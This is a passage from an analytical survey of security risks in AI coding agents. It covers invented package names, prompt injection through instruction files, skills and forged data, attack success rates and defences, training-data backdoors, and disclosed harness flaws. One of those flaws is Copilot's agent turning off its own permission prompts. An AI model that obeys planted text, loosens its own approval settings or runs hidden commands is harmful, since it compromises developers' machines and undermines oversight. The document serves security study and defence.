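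PackMonitor guarantees only that a package with the chosen name exists. When a model would otherwise have invented a name, it must choose a real one, which may be unsuitable or malicious. Liu and colleagues counted invented names but did not check whether the replacements were the right packages. They also tested only chat answers with Python install commands, so the result of zero invented names does not cover dependency files or the work of agents. The filter needs access to token probabilities, so a company that offers a model online could add it, but developers who use the service usually cannot.

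Checking that a package exists no longer helps once an attacker has registered its name, so a useful check must also assess whether the package is trustworthy. Jha and colleagues recommend looking at its age, origin and reputation before an agent installs it. They add that conventional scanners may miss a new malicious package if nobody has reported it yet. The hardest part is to avoid rejecting legitimate new projects, which also start without a reputation.

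Early evidence for such broader checks is encouraging but limited. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a check that rejects install commands for misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known-vulnerable packages. It caught 10 of their 11 attack scenarios, according to Sharma and colleagues, but the researchers had designed these attacks themselves. Raj and Sahu found that a simple rule based on two features of a package worked as well as their trained detector. An attacker who knew such a rule could probably satisfy it, for example by adding a link to a GitHub page.

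### The missing measurement

The probability that an assistant's request ends in slopsquatting is the product of four others:

*P*(attack succeeds) = *P*(model invents a name) × *P*(attacker holds that name) × *P*(someone installs it) × *P*(its code runs)

Each factor after the first is conditional on the earlier events having happened. Churilov's data put the first at 2% to 3% of answers without a registry search. The 1% registration rate cannot be used for the second, because it includes registrations that were not attacks and counts every invented name equally, whereas an attacker would pick the names that models repeat most often. The third is probably higher at L3, where the agent can install a package without a developer choosing it first. The fourth depends on the package manager's settings and the sandbox.

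Jha and colleagues know of no study of this whole chain under realistic permissions. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) measured package invention and installation in working agents exposed to manipulative text, but it did so in separate tasks, so the results cannot be multiplied together.

The closest experiment, by Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), tested repositories. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* describes how the researchers asked coding assistants to download popular projects by name without naming their owners. The assistants sometimes guessed the wrong owner, and the researchers had registered some of the wrong addresses and placed instructions there. Across eight combinations of product, model and attack, with 20 attempts each, the assistants fetched the researchers' version in 35% to 100% of attempts and carried out the planted instructions in 20% to 65% of all attempts.

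These rates do not carry over to packages. Downloading a repository does not normally run any code, so the attack succeeded only if the assistant also obeyed the text it found. A package attack does not face that obstacle, because an installation script can run without the model reading anything. On the other hand, Spira and colleagues had already registered the addresses and chose projects whose owners the models were likely to get wrong. A comparable test for packages would give agents ordinary tasks and realistic permissions, place harmless packages under names that models often invent, and record how many runs reach each step.

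## Controlled attacks on coding assistants

Prompt injection works through text that the model reads, whereas a malicious package can take over a laptop without the model reading any hostile text. Researchers test prompt injection by planting hostile text where an agent will read it, giving the agent an ordinary task and recording what it does. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends on what the researchers count as success, how many attempts they make and whether they can improve an attack that has failed.

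### How hostile text becomes an action

An attacker needs to put text where the agent will later read it. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many such places, and even a file's name can carry an instruction. The main routes differ in who can use them and when the text reaches the model.

| Route | Who can write the text | When the agent reads it |
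|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | The project's contributors, or the author of a file that the developer copied | Usually at the start of a session |
| Issues and pull requests | On a public project, almost anyone | When it works on the issue or reviews the change |
| Documentation and web pages | The page's author, and sometimes people who comment on it | When it looks something up |
| Tool results | Whoever runs the connected service, and anyone who can post to it | After a tool call |
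| Extensions | The publisher | When the extension loads, or when a task calls for it |

Text in the context window can cause harm if the model follows an instruction in it or copies harmful code that looks like a recommended example. The model may also accept a false statement, such as that the project's maintainer recommended a certain command, and rely on it while doing exactly what the developer asked. The harmful step may run immediately as a tool call, or the model may write it into the project, where the developer runs it later.

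### Planted instructions

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an early large test of attacks through instruction files. The researchers took five sets of coding rules that developers share online and paired each with a suitable open-source project. They then added a request for a harmful command to the rules, drawn from a set of 314 based on 70 techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how attackers behave. They asked the editor to reorganise the project's code according to the rules and logged the commands it ran.

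On one TypeScript project, attacks succeeded least often against Copilot running Gemini 2.5 Pro (41.1%) and most often against Cursor in the mode that chooses a model automatically (83.4%). In that mode, the success rate against Cursor ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. Success also depended on the assistant running the model. Claude 4 Sonnet ran the attacker's command in 69.1% of tests in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot.

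Liu and colleagues measured these rates with automatic approval of commands switched on, so nobody was supervising the agents. They also counted an attack as successful even if the agent carried out only part of it. This inflates the rates only slightly, because 89.6% of the successful attacks in a sample they checked by hand had run in full.

In other respects the test favored the editors, because the planted text was plain and the researchers ran each test once without revising attacks that failed. In a smaller test with 20 requests, one change to how the planted text presented the command reduced successes from 15 to zero, while changes to the developer's own request had little effect. Blocking the terminal would not have solved the problem. When the planted instruction was to put the command in the project's source code, the harmful code appeared there in 277 of 314 tests.

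The tests used editor versions from mid-2025. The 2026 article by Liu and colleagues repeats the range of 41% to 84% without new tests, so it is not evidence about current products. Maloyan and Namiot's review of 78 studies misreports the range, giving 84% as the rate for stealing data and 41% as the rate for establishing lasting access. In the original tests, the two ends of the range come from different editors and projects, and attempts to send data out were the least successful type of attack, at 55.6%.

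### Poisoned examples in skills

A skill is an extension made up mainly of written guidance and example code for one kind of task, such as editing presentations. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, hid harmful steps in the examples and configuration templates of skills. Agents tend to treat such examples as the correct way to do the task, so they may copy and run the harmful steps without being told to. Security experts designed 81 of these skills, and Claude Opus 4.6 expanded the set to 1,070.

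Qu and colleagues tested all the skills on eight combinations of harness and model. Depending on the combination, the agent at least wrote the harmful code in 11.6% to 33.5% of tests, and also ran it in 2.3% to 27.1%. They tested three of the models in both Claude Code, which has several safeguards of its own, and OpenHands, which in this test relied on the model to refuse.

| Model | Ran the harmful code in Claude Code | Ran the harmful code in OpenHands |
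|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 10.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 27.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 25.5% |

In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-4.7 looked equally safe, but in OpenHands GLM-4.7 ran the harmful code more than twice as often. A model's rate in one product therefore does not reliably predict its rate in another. The two products also differ in ways unrelated to security, so their safeguards may not explain the whole gap.

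Some of the rates are too low because they count technical failures as failed attacks. Timeouts and other errors ended 64.5% of MiniMax-M2.5's runs in OpenHands, and it ran the harmful code in 72% of the remaining runs. Excluding runs with errors raises GPT-5.4's rate in Codex from 3.8% to 9.8%.

Open instructions to run harmful code failed in all 1,070 attempts against Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The hidden examples succeeded 25 times, a small number, but enough to show that complete resistance to one form of attack may not carry over to another. A conventional code scanner using static analysis flagged 90.7% of the skills, and only 2.5% got past both the scanner and the model.

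The experiment started with the poisoned skill already installed, but getting a developer to install it is the hardest step for a real attacker. Each test request also called for exactly what the skill offered. The rates therefore apply only to developers who have installed a poisoned skill and are using it.

### Forged data

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack that doesn't give the agent instructions. When an agent fetches the comments on a bug report, it receives a structured record with each author's name and text. GitHub supplies the name, so the agent can reasonably rely on it, but the commenter writes the text. An attacker can make part of a comment look like a separate entry under the maintainer's name.

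An ordinary program would not mistake an imitation entry for a real one, because it follows exact rules for where each entry ends. A language model infers the structure from the text, and Choi and colleagues found that even inexact imitations often worked. A developer can sensibly tell the agent to apply only the maintainer's fix, but the agent may still run a stranger's command after misattributing it to the maintainer.

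The researchers demonstrated this on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In a second demonstration, a forged record made it appear that the agent had already inspected a pull request and found harmless code. The agent then merged the real, malicious changes without reading them. All three products asked for permission before merging, but the explanation they showed the user was based on the same false record.

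These demonstrations show that the attack is possible. To measure how often it works, Choi and colleagues ran two other tests. In the first, six models from late 2025 answered questions about structured data, and forged entries in JSON, a common data format, misled them in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases. The second test used an agent based on GPT-5.2 in simulated workplaces with email, banking and similar services. Attacks using forged data succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attempts, while those using planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935. The researchers then added defences one at a time.

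| Defence added to the agent | Success rate of forged data |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Filter that looks for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| Second model that compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan made before the agent reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random labels on data fields, which an attacker cannot guess | 28.7% |
| Rules on which actions the agent may take | 22.2% |
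| Strict tracking of where each piece of data came from | 0% |

The filter detected none of the forgeries because they contained no instructions to find. The second model also failed, because the agent was still doing the task the user had set. Strict tracking stopped every attack but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. With random labels, the agent still completed 83.3% of tasks.

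The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% probably overstates how much more dangerous forged data is than planted instructions. The instructions came from an existing public benchmark, so developers had had time to train models against similar attacks, while the forgeries were new. Neither test involved programming tasks, so the rates may differ for coding agents.

### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

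A low success rate can give false comfort if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 0.99. The chance that 100 in a row fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with a probability of about 63%. In general, for a chance *p* per attempt and *n* attempts:

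*P*(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attack always works on 1% of agents because of their setup and never works on the other 99%, the average success rate is again 1%, but repeating the attack 100 times on one randomly chosen agent leaves the chance of success at 1%. Attempts can also be near copies of each other, so they succeed or fail together. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may contain the same attack many times.

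Dependence can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure may become more likely to succeed with every attempt, and the formula's figure is then too low. But a developer who notices a failed attempt may block the rest.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security firm Gray Swan found a success rate against the model of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. The formula, which assumes independent attempts, predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Its prediction was roughly right for ten attempts but far too high for 100, probably because some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

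### Rates for models released in 2026

Developers now publish injection rates in system cards, the test reports they release with their models. VentureBeat gives figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from the card for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Claude Opus 5. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the share of attacks that OpenAI's model resisted; the table gives the attack success rate instead.

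| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, 1 attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% (57.1% with added safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
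| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | Injection through outside content | 2.87% | Cross |

The attack success rates for coding are far below those in *Your AI, My Shell*. Much of the difference is probably real progress, since the tests of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 let the attacker adapt and the 2025 experiment did not. But the tests also differ in their tasks, attacks and definitions of success, so the ratio of the rates would not measure the improvement.

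Even neighbouring rows are hard to compare. Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in coding and the later Opus 4.8 does not, so either the model became easier to attack or the test became harder. A perfect score also doesn't rule out a small risk, because an attack that works on average once in 200 attempts has a 37% chance of failing in all 200.

The 0.41% rate for Fable 5 comes from a test with 200 attempts per scenario, and comparing it with rates in other system cards requires knowing whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% of single attempts succeeded, the probability of at least one success in 200 independent attempts would be 56%. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, it already includes the repetition, and the model is much safer than under the first reading.

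OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of injections that arrived directly in the conversation but only 97.13% of those in outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. The lower rate matters more for coding agents because they constantly read files and tool results. OpenAI also calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cannot be used to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's because resistance rates don't show how strong the attacks were.

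Outside testers have had more success. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office and business tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider it covers. PromptArmor knows of no other benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model resisted the attacks in other benchmarks partly because of which attacks the testers chose.

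Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode with Opus 5 that worked 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. This is consistent with the low rates in the system card, which average over many attacks, because Rehberger's figure is for one attack that an expert had tailored to the product. Companies can use the average to judge how an agent copes with ordinary hostile text, but those facing a determined attacker should look at the most effective attack anyone has found.

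### Training models to resist

One defence is to train the model to rank its sources, so that the developer's instructions take priority over text in a file or tool result. Another is to train it on examples of injection paired with the right response. Maloyan and Namiot cite one such method, SecAlign, which reduced the attack success rate from 96% to 2% in its own evaluation. Developers can also put a separate filter in front of the model to detect hostile text.

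Such results often depend on attacks that do not change in response to the defence. Maloyan and Namiot report a study by Nasr and colleagues that tested six detection systems with adaptive attacks, which searched automatically for wording that would get through. The systems' developers had reported that attacks succeeded at rates ranging from under 3% to under 12%. The adaptive attacks succeeded 78% to 93% of the time. Maloyan and Namiot summarise this as "more than 85%", although the rate was 85% or lower for three of the six systems in their table. Maloyan and Namiot ran no experiments, and the systems tested are older than the models of 2026.

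Zorz describes research in which training on a larger number of injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. If most of the examples are versions of one attack, a model may learn to recognise that attack instead of learning which sources to trust. Even a model that always ranks instructions above data can be fooled by forged data like that used by Choi and colleagues. It can still act on a false author's name, because the real name and the false one are both data.

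### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also try to influence a model before anyone uses it. Models learn to program largely from public code, and anyone can publish code. The attacker publishes files in which a certain feature, called a trigger, always appears together with insecure code. A model trained on these files may learn to write insecure code whenever the trigger appears in its input. It behaves normally otherwise, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

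In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster and colleagues (2021) poisoned code completion models so that they suggested weak encryption settings. The researchers could limit the effect to the files of a chosen project or developer, but a scanner could still find the insecure code in the training files. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani and colleagues, 2023) made detection harder by leaving the suspicious part of the code out of those files. The model instead learned to fill the gap with a word from the prompt.

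In the 2025 paper *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text. This suggests that a larger volume of training data does not by itself protect large models. The trigger made the models produce gibberish, which is simpler than writing plausible code with a hidden flaw, and the models were much smaller than those behind leading coding assistants. Poisoning a current assistant this way is therefore a credible threat, but these experiments do not show how likely it is to work.

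### From the laboratory to real attacks

Most of these experiments measure only the middle of an attack. They start with hostile text already in front of the agent, and many stop once the agent has run a command in a test environment. A real attacker must first get the text to a developer whose agent will read it, and afterwards the command must reach something of value. As with slopsquatting, the overall risk is a product of conditional probabilities:

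*P*(harm) = *P*(agent reads the text) × *P*(agent acts on it) × *P*(the action causes harm)

The attack success rate estimates only the second factor. The first depends on what attackers do and which sources developers connect, and the third depends on the agent's permissions and sandbox. An 84% success rate therefore does not predict what share of developers will suffer an attack.

A low success rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker may not care which developer falls victim. If 10,000 agents read the same hostile comment and each has a 0.41% chance of acting on it, the expected number of victims is 41. This average holds even if the outcomes are not independent, but the actual number could vary enormously between attacks. Many of those agents would be running the same model in the same harness, so a given attack may fail against nearly all of them or succeed against thousands.

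## Vulnerabilities found in released coding tools

A model that ignores every hostile instruction still cannot protect a developer if the harness runs an attacker's command before contacting the model. Such flaws lie in ordinary program code, and most public evidence of them comes from researchers' disclosures. A researcher finds a flaw in a released product, builds a harmless demonstration (often opening the calculator) and reports it privately to the vendor. If the vendor accepts the report, it normally releases a fix. The flaw often receives a CVE identifier and a severity score out of 10, and the researcher publishes the details.

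A vulnerability disclosure is strong but narrow evidence that a particular version of a product let an attacker do a particular thing. Anyone with that version can check the claim. How serious the vulnerability is depends largely on what the attacker must already control and what the victim must do.

### Agents that can change their own permissions

In mid-2025, GitHub Copilot could turn off its own permission prompts in the editor Visual Studio Code. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the finder's own report, describes how Copilot's agent mode could create and change project files without asking, and saved each change immediately instead of showing it for review first. It could therefore change the project's editor settings, which included an experimental option to approve every action automatically.

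An attacker had to get the agent to read hostile text with instructions to turn on automatic approval and then run a command. The agent could change the setting without approval because the change counted as a file edit. Once automatic approval was on, commands needed no approval either. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. In one demonstration, it connected the developer's computer to a remote server that could control it.

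The finder reported the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, fixed it that August. The attack worked only if the model obeyed the planted text. Hiding the instructions in invisible characters worked several times but was unreliable, partly because models often refused. The injection success rates measured in controlled attacks therefore matter here too, but the flaw determined how much damage a successful injection could do.

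Protecting one setting does not fix the underlying design error. Embrace The Red found that Copilot could also write to files that define tasks for the editor to run, and could add malicious MCP servers. When developers use several agents on one project, one agent might loosen the restrictions on another. Embrace The Red recommends that a person approve file changes before the agent makes them. Storing security settings where the agent cannot write would depend less on that person's attention.

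GitHub did not expect better models to solve the problem soon. Its researcher Michael Stepankin found that Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant to test attacks on Copilot Chat, but he could still trick it reliably, according to The Stack. He concluded that people still needed to monitor the model's actions carefully.

### Missing and outdated approval

An editor's MCP configuration is a text file that can list programs for the editor to start, so anyone who can change the file may be able to run a command on the developer's machine. In August 2025, researchers disclosed two flaws in how Cursor protected this file.

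Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, described CVE-2025-54135, a flaw in Cursor, for the security company Aim Labs. Cursor did not ask for approval when its agent created a new MCP configuration file. If the agent read a hostile message from an outside service, the message could lead it to write such a file, and Cursor would run the command inside. According to Cursor's advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, the attack required a successful prompt injection first. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.

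The second flaw, CVE-2025-54136, required no injection. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported it for the security company Check Point in *CVE-2025-54136*. Cursor asked for approval before it first used a project's MCP configuration, but it continued to trust that configuration after someone changed it. A malicious collaborator on a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace its command. The new command would run on the colleague's machine without Cursor asking again.

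An attacker could also edit the file directly on the victim's machine, according to Cursor's advisory as quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025). This route is less worrying because someone who can already change files on a machine often has other ways to attack it. The flaw scored 7.2 for severity, compared with 8.6 for the one Abu reported. Version 1.3 fixed this flaw too, by asking for new approval whenever the configuration changes.

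To fix the first flaw, Cursor had to treat writing the configuration as seriously as running a command. To fix the second, it had to tie each approval to the exact content the user had seen. A program can do this by storing a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the approved file's content, and checking that the file still matches it before every use.

### Project files that act before the user agrees

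When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, many coding tools ask whether the developer trusts it. This protects the developer only if nothing in the project can run before they answer. In Claude Code, a project's settings could start MCP servers before the trust prompt appeared. A developer only had to download a malicious project and start Claude Code in it for an attacker to be able to run commands with the developer's access.

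Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-59536, in October 2025. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) presented Check Point's findings the following February, along with a related flaw that exposed the keys customers use to access Anthropic's models. *TrustFall*, a report by another security company, Adversa AI, lists three Claude Code flaws, all from a six-month period, that let a project's settings give the project too much power.

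| Flaw | Date | What a malicious project could do | Fix in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | October 2025 | Start MCP servers before the trust prompt | Version 1.0.111 waits until after the prompt |
| CVE-2026-21852 | January 2026 | Redirect the traffic meant for Anthropic to an attacker | Version 2.0.65 no longer accepts this setting from a project |
| CVE-2026-33068 | March 2026 | Skip the trust prompt by switching on a mode that bypasses permissions | Version 2.1.53 no longer accepts this setting from a project |

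Cursor's command-line tool had a similar flaw. *CVE-2025-64109* (2025), a record published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes how a project's MCP configuration could run a command without warning as soon as the victim opened the project. A version from September 2025 fixed the flaw.

The same error can occur in parts of the harness that are unrelated to AI. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight flaws that Manifold Security disclosed in seven command-line agents. A project's Git configuration can name a helper program for Git to run when it checks which files have changed. The agents made this check in the background, often at startup, and so ran whatever program the project named. Claude Code and Hermes did this before the user had accepted the trust prompt, and Qwen Code did it before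 the user had logged in.

This attack has a stricter precondition than the others, because the victim must receive the project as a folder with its hidden Git data intact, for example in an archive or on a USB stick. An ordinary download through Git does not copy the attacker's configuration. When Manifold retested the agents on 1 September 2026, four of the eight flaws were still exploitable, including one of the two in Claude Code.

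Fixes do not always last. In November 2025, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it no longer made this check before the trust prompt. Manifold found the old behaviour again in a version released in June 2026, and Anthropic fixed it again. Visual Studio Code and JetBrains editors had comparable trust-prompt flaws in 2021, before coding agents existed, which supports the view that many of the weaknesses in these tools are old. Sandboxes can also fail because the harness may run some programs outside them, as it did with these Git helpers.

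### Plugins that differ from the reviewed version

A plugin can become malicious after it has been reviewed, so marketplaces for agent plugins can "pin" each plugin to one reviewed version. Git gives every saved version of a project an identifier calculated from its content, so the identifier should always lead to the same code.

On 17 September 2026, Nevo, Granat and Hoffman of the security company AIR disclosed a way around plugin version pinning in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could exploit the way Git looks up names so that the request led to different code. The agent would install that code and still report it as the reviewed version. Gemini CLI did fetch the correct version, but a later step could replace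 it.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to do anything when it happens. However, the victim must already use a plugin from the marketplace, and the attacker must own or have taken over its repository. The attacker can then run code with all the access the agent has. Reviewing and pinning plugins does not protect a company from the attack.

To fix the flaw, the agent only has to compare the installed code with the pin and stop if they differ. Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* on 21 September that two vendors had released fixes, Anthropic with version 2.1.179 of Claude Code and OpenAI with version 0.146.0 of Codex. Copilot users were still waiting for one from Microsoft. Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI, because it was retiring the product.

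Marketplaces cannot fix the flaw because the agent looks up the pinned version on the user's machine. They could accept plugins only from hosting services that forbid the misleading names, but this would exclude services that the agents officially support, and it would not help users of Gemini CLI. AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, arguing that it attacks the distribution of plugins instead of the agent. This argument is hard to reconcile with AIR's finding that the missing check belongs in the agent. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and advertises that neither was affected.

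### A repository with nothing malicious in it

The vendor could fix each of the flaws above by adding or moving a specific check. On 25 June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN security team demonstrated an attack on Claude Code that is harder to fix. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* describes a repository with normal-looking setup notes and no malicious code or instructions. When a developer asked Claude Code to set up the project, the agent followed the notes.

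The setup steps led the agent to fetch a command from outside the repository and run it. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports that the researchers had stored this command in DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. The command opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware*, an attacker would then control the developer's account and could reach its secrets, access keys and code.

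The attack requires a developer to ask an agent to set up a stranger's project, and the agent must be able to run commands and reach the network. Both conditions are common. Scanning the repository beforehand would not reveal the harmful command, and the attacker could change that command at any time. A permission prompt might not help much either, because the step is routine.

There is no obvious single fix, since setting up software usually involves downloading and running code from elsewhere. A person who followed the same notes could also be compromised. The agent makes the attack easier because it works through several layers of setup without checking why a project needs them. The main remaining defence is to limit what the agent can access.

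### Whose responsibility is a trusted project?

Vendors and researchers disagree about what happens after the user accepts a trust prompt. Adversa AI showed in spring 2026 that a project could include an MCP server and settings that approved it. If a developer opened the project in Claude Code and accepted the trust prompt, the server started immediately, without any action by the model. It ran outside any sandbox and with the developer's full access.

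Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability. It reasoned that a user who agrees to trust a folder consents to the project's entire configuration, so a program that starts afterwards has the user's permission. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may define vulnerabilities this way, but objects that users cannot see what they are agreeing to.

Until version 2.1, Claude Code's folder-trust prompt included a warning that the project's MCP configuration could run code, and users could trust the folder without turning on its MCP servers. The newer prompt shows the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a statement that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". "Here" is misleading because an MCP server can read any file the developer can, including files in other projects and stored passwords.

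Adversa AI found the same basic behaviour in three other command-line agents, although their prompts differed.

| Agent | Prompt mentions MCP servers | Prompt lists each server | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |

The vendors' position is reasonable when a developer intends to run the project, because its tests and build scripts can contain malware as easily as its MCP configuration can. A warning about MCP servers would cover only one of several dangers. Teams also legitimately share their configuration, and more prompts could worsen approval fatigue.

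The position is weaker when someone opens a stranger's project only to have the agent explain it or check it for malware, because that person has not decided to run anything. Anthropic's own design choices also count against it. Claude Code does not let a project switch on some other risky settings, and if a project tries to bypass permission prompts, Claude Code shows a red warning with "No, exit" preselected. The bypass lets the agent use its built-in tools freely, but an attack still depends on the agent taking a harmful action. An MCP server can run the attacker's program directly, yet Claude Code gives no separate warning about it.

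In a build pipeline, Claude Code runs without a user and skips the trust prompt, so consent cannot justify the behaviour. Adversa AI demonstrated that a pull request containing a malicious MCP configuration could then steal the pipeline's credentials. Adversa advises running Claude Code unattended only on changes that someone has already reviewed, SecurityWeek reports. Google has moved in this direction with Gemini CLI. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, after researchers bypassed the tool's restrictions and stole credentials, Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed how the tool decides what to trust when it runs without a user.

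For interactive use, Adversa AI recommends a separate prompt for MCP servers that lists each one and preselects refusal. It also recommends that Claude Code ignore a project's attempts to approve its own servers. The second measure is more convincing because it works even if the user isn't paying attention. Companies can already impose such a rule through central settings that a project cannot override. The prompt depends on users' judgment, but a server's name may reveal little about what it does, and few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused even a plainly dangerous command. Adversa AI also compared only the wording of prompts, not how people respond to them.

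### Why CVE counts are a poor measure of risk

The number of CVEs does not show which product is safest. Claude Code appears in three of the five groups of cases above, but it is the most widely used agent in JetBrains' survey, which makes it an attractive subject for researchers. Adversa AI began with Claude Code and found the same behaviour in the other three agents only when it checked them later. If it had tested only Claude Code, the flaw would have looked unique to that product. Companies that publish such research often sell security products, which gives them a reason to choose well-known targets and give their findings dramatic names.

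The count also depends on what a vendor accepts as a vulnerability. A CVE was issued for starting a project's MCP servers before the trust prompt, but not for starting them just after an uninformative prompt. OpenAI, by contrast, published three CVEs for the Git configuration problem in Codex alone. A vendor that investigates reports thoroughly and publishes its flaws can therefore look less secure than one that does neither.

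Different researchers often find the same flaw. At least two others found the Copilot flaw reported in Embrace The Red, and OpenAI credited its three CVEs to three unrelated groups. This may mean that researchers are all searching in the same places and leaving other parts of these products unexamined. It also suggests that some flaws are not hard to find, so criminals could have found them too.

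Demonstrating that a flaw can be exploited does not show whether criminals have exploited it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no exploitation of the Copilot flaw in an assessment dated 13 August 2025, included in MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* record. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* describes no attacks on the two Cursor flaws before their disclosure. These findings are reassuring but weak, because a victim may never learn how an attacker got in, and they cover only the period around disclosure. Once the details are public, attackers can use them against anyone who has not updated, and users of Gemini CLI will have no update that fixes Plugin4Shell.

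## Studies of repositories and extension marketplaces

Several groups have examined public projects on GitHub to see how agents affect actual software. They looked at the code that agents contributed and the settings and extensions that agents load. These studies cover real tasks rather than benchmark tasks, but researchers often have to infer who wrote which code.

### Known-vulnerable dependencies

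Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, compared the dependencies that agents and people chose in 2,807 popular projects. They collected 117,062 dependency changes from 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people. For each change that added or updated a package, they checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public when the pull request was opened.

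| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of these with a safe version available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Share of these that needed a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

Agents made about eight more vulnerable choices per 1,000 than people, and their choices were harder to repair. A major upgrade, such as from version 1 of a package to version 2, can break code that relies on the old behaviour. Singla and colleagues did not test why agents' choices lagged further behind. One likely reason is that models sometimes write version numbers from memory, as they did in the YUL experiments.

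The dependencies that agents chose brought in 290 critical vulnerabilities and those that people chose brought in 305, just under 8 per 1,000 dependencies for both. The agents' excess vulnerabilities were mainly of moderate and high severity.

Agents introduced 98 more vulnerable dependencies than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. This is weak evidence that people are more skilled, because a developer whose job is to repair old dependencies will fix many. Singla and colleagues do not know whether agents and people had similar tasks. The tasks seem to have differed, since people's pull requests contained almost ten dependency changes on average and agents' contained fewer than two. A vulnerable package also may not endanger the project, which might never use the flawed part.

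### How often agents add a dependency

In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) examined 26,760 pull requests from the same dataset and found that only 345 (1.3%) added a dependency.

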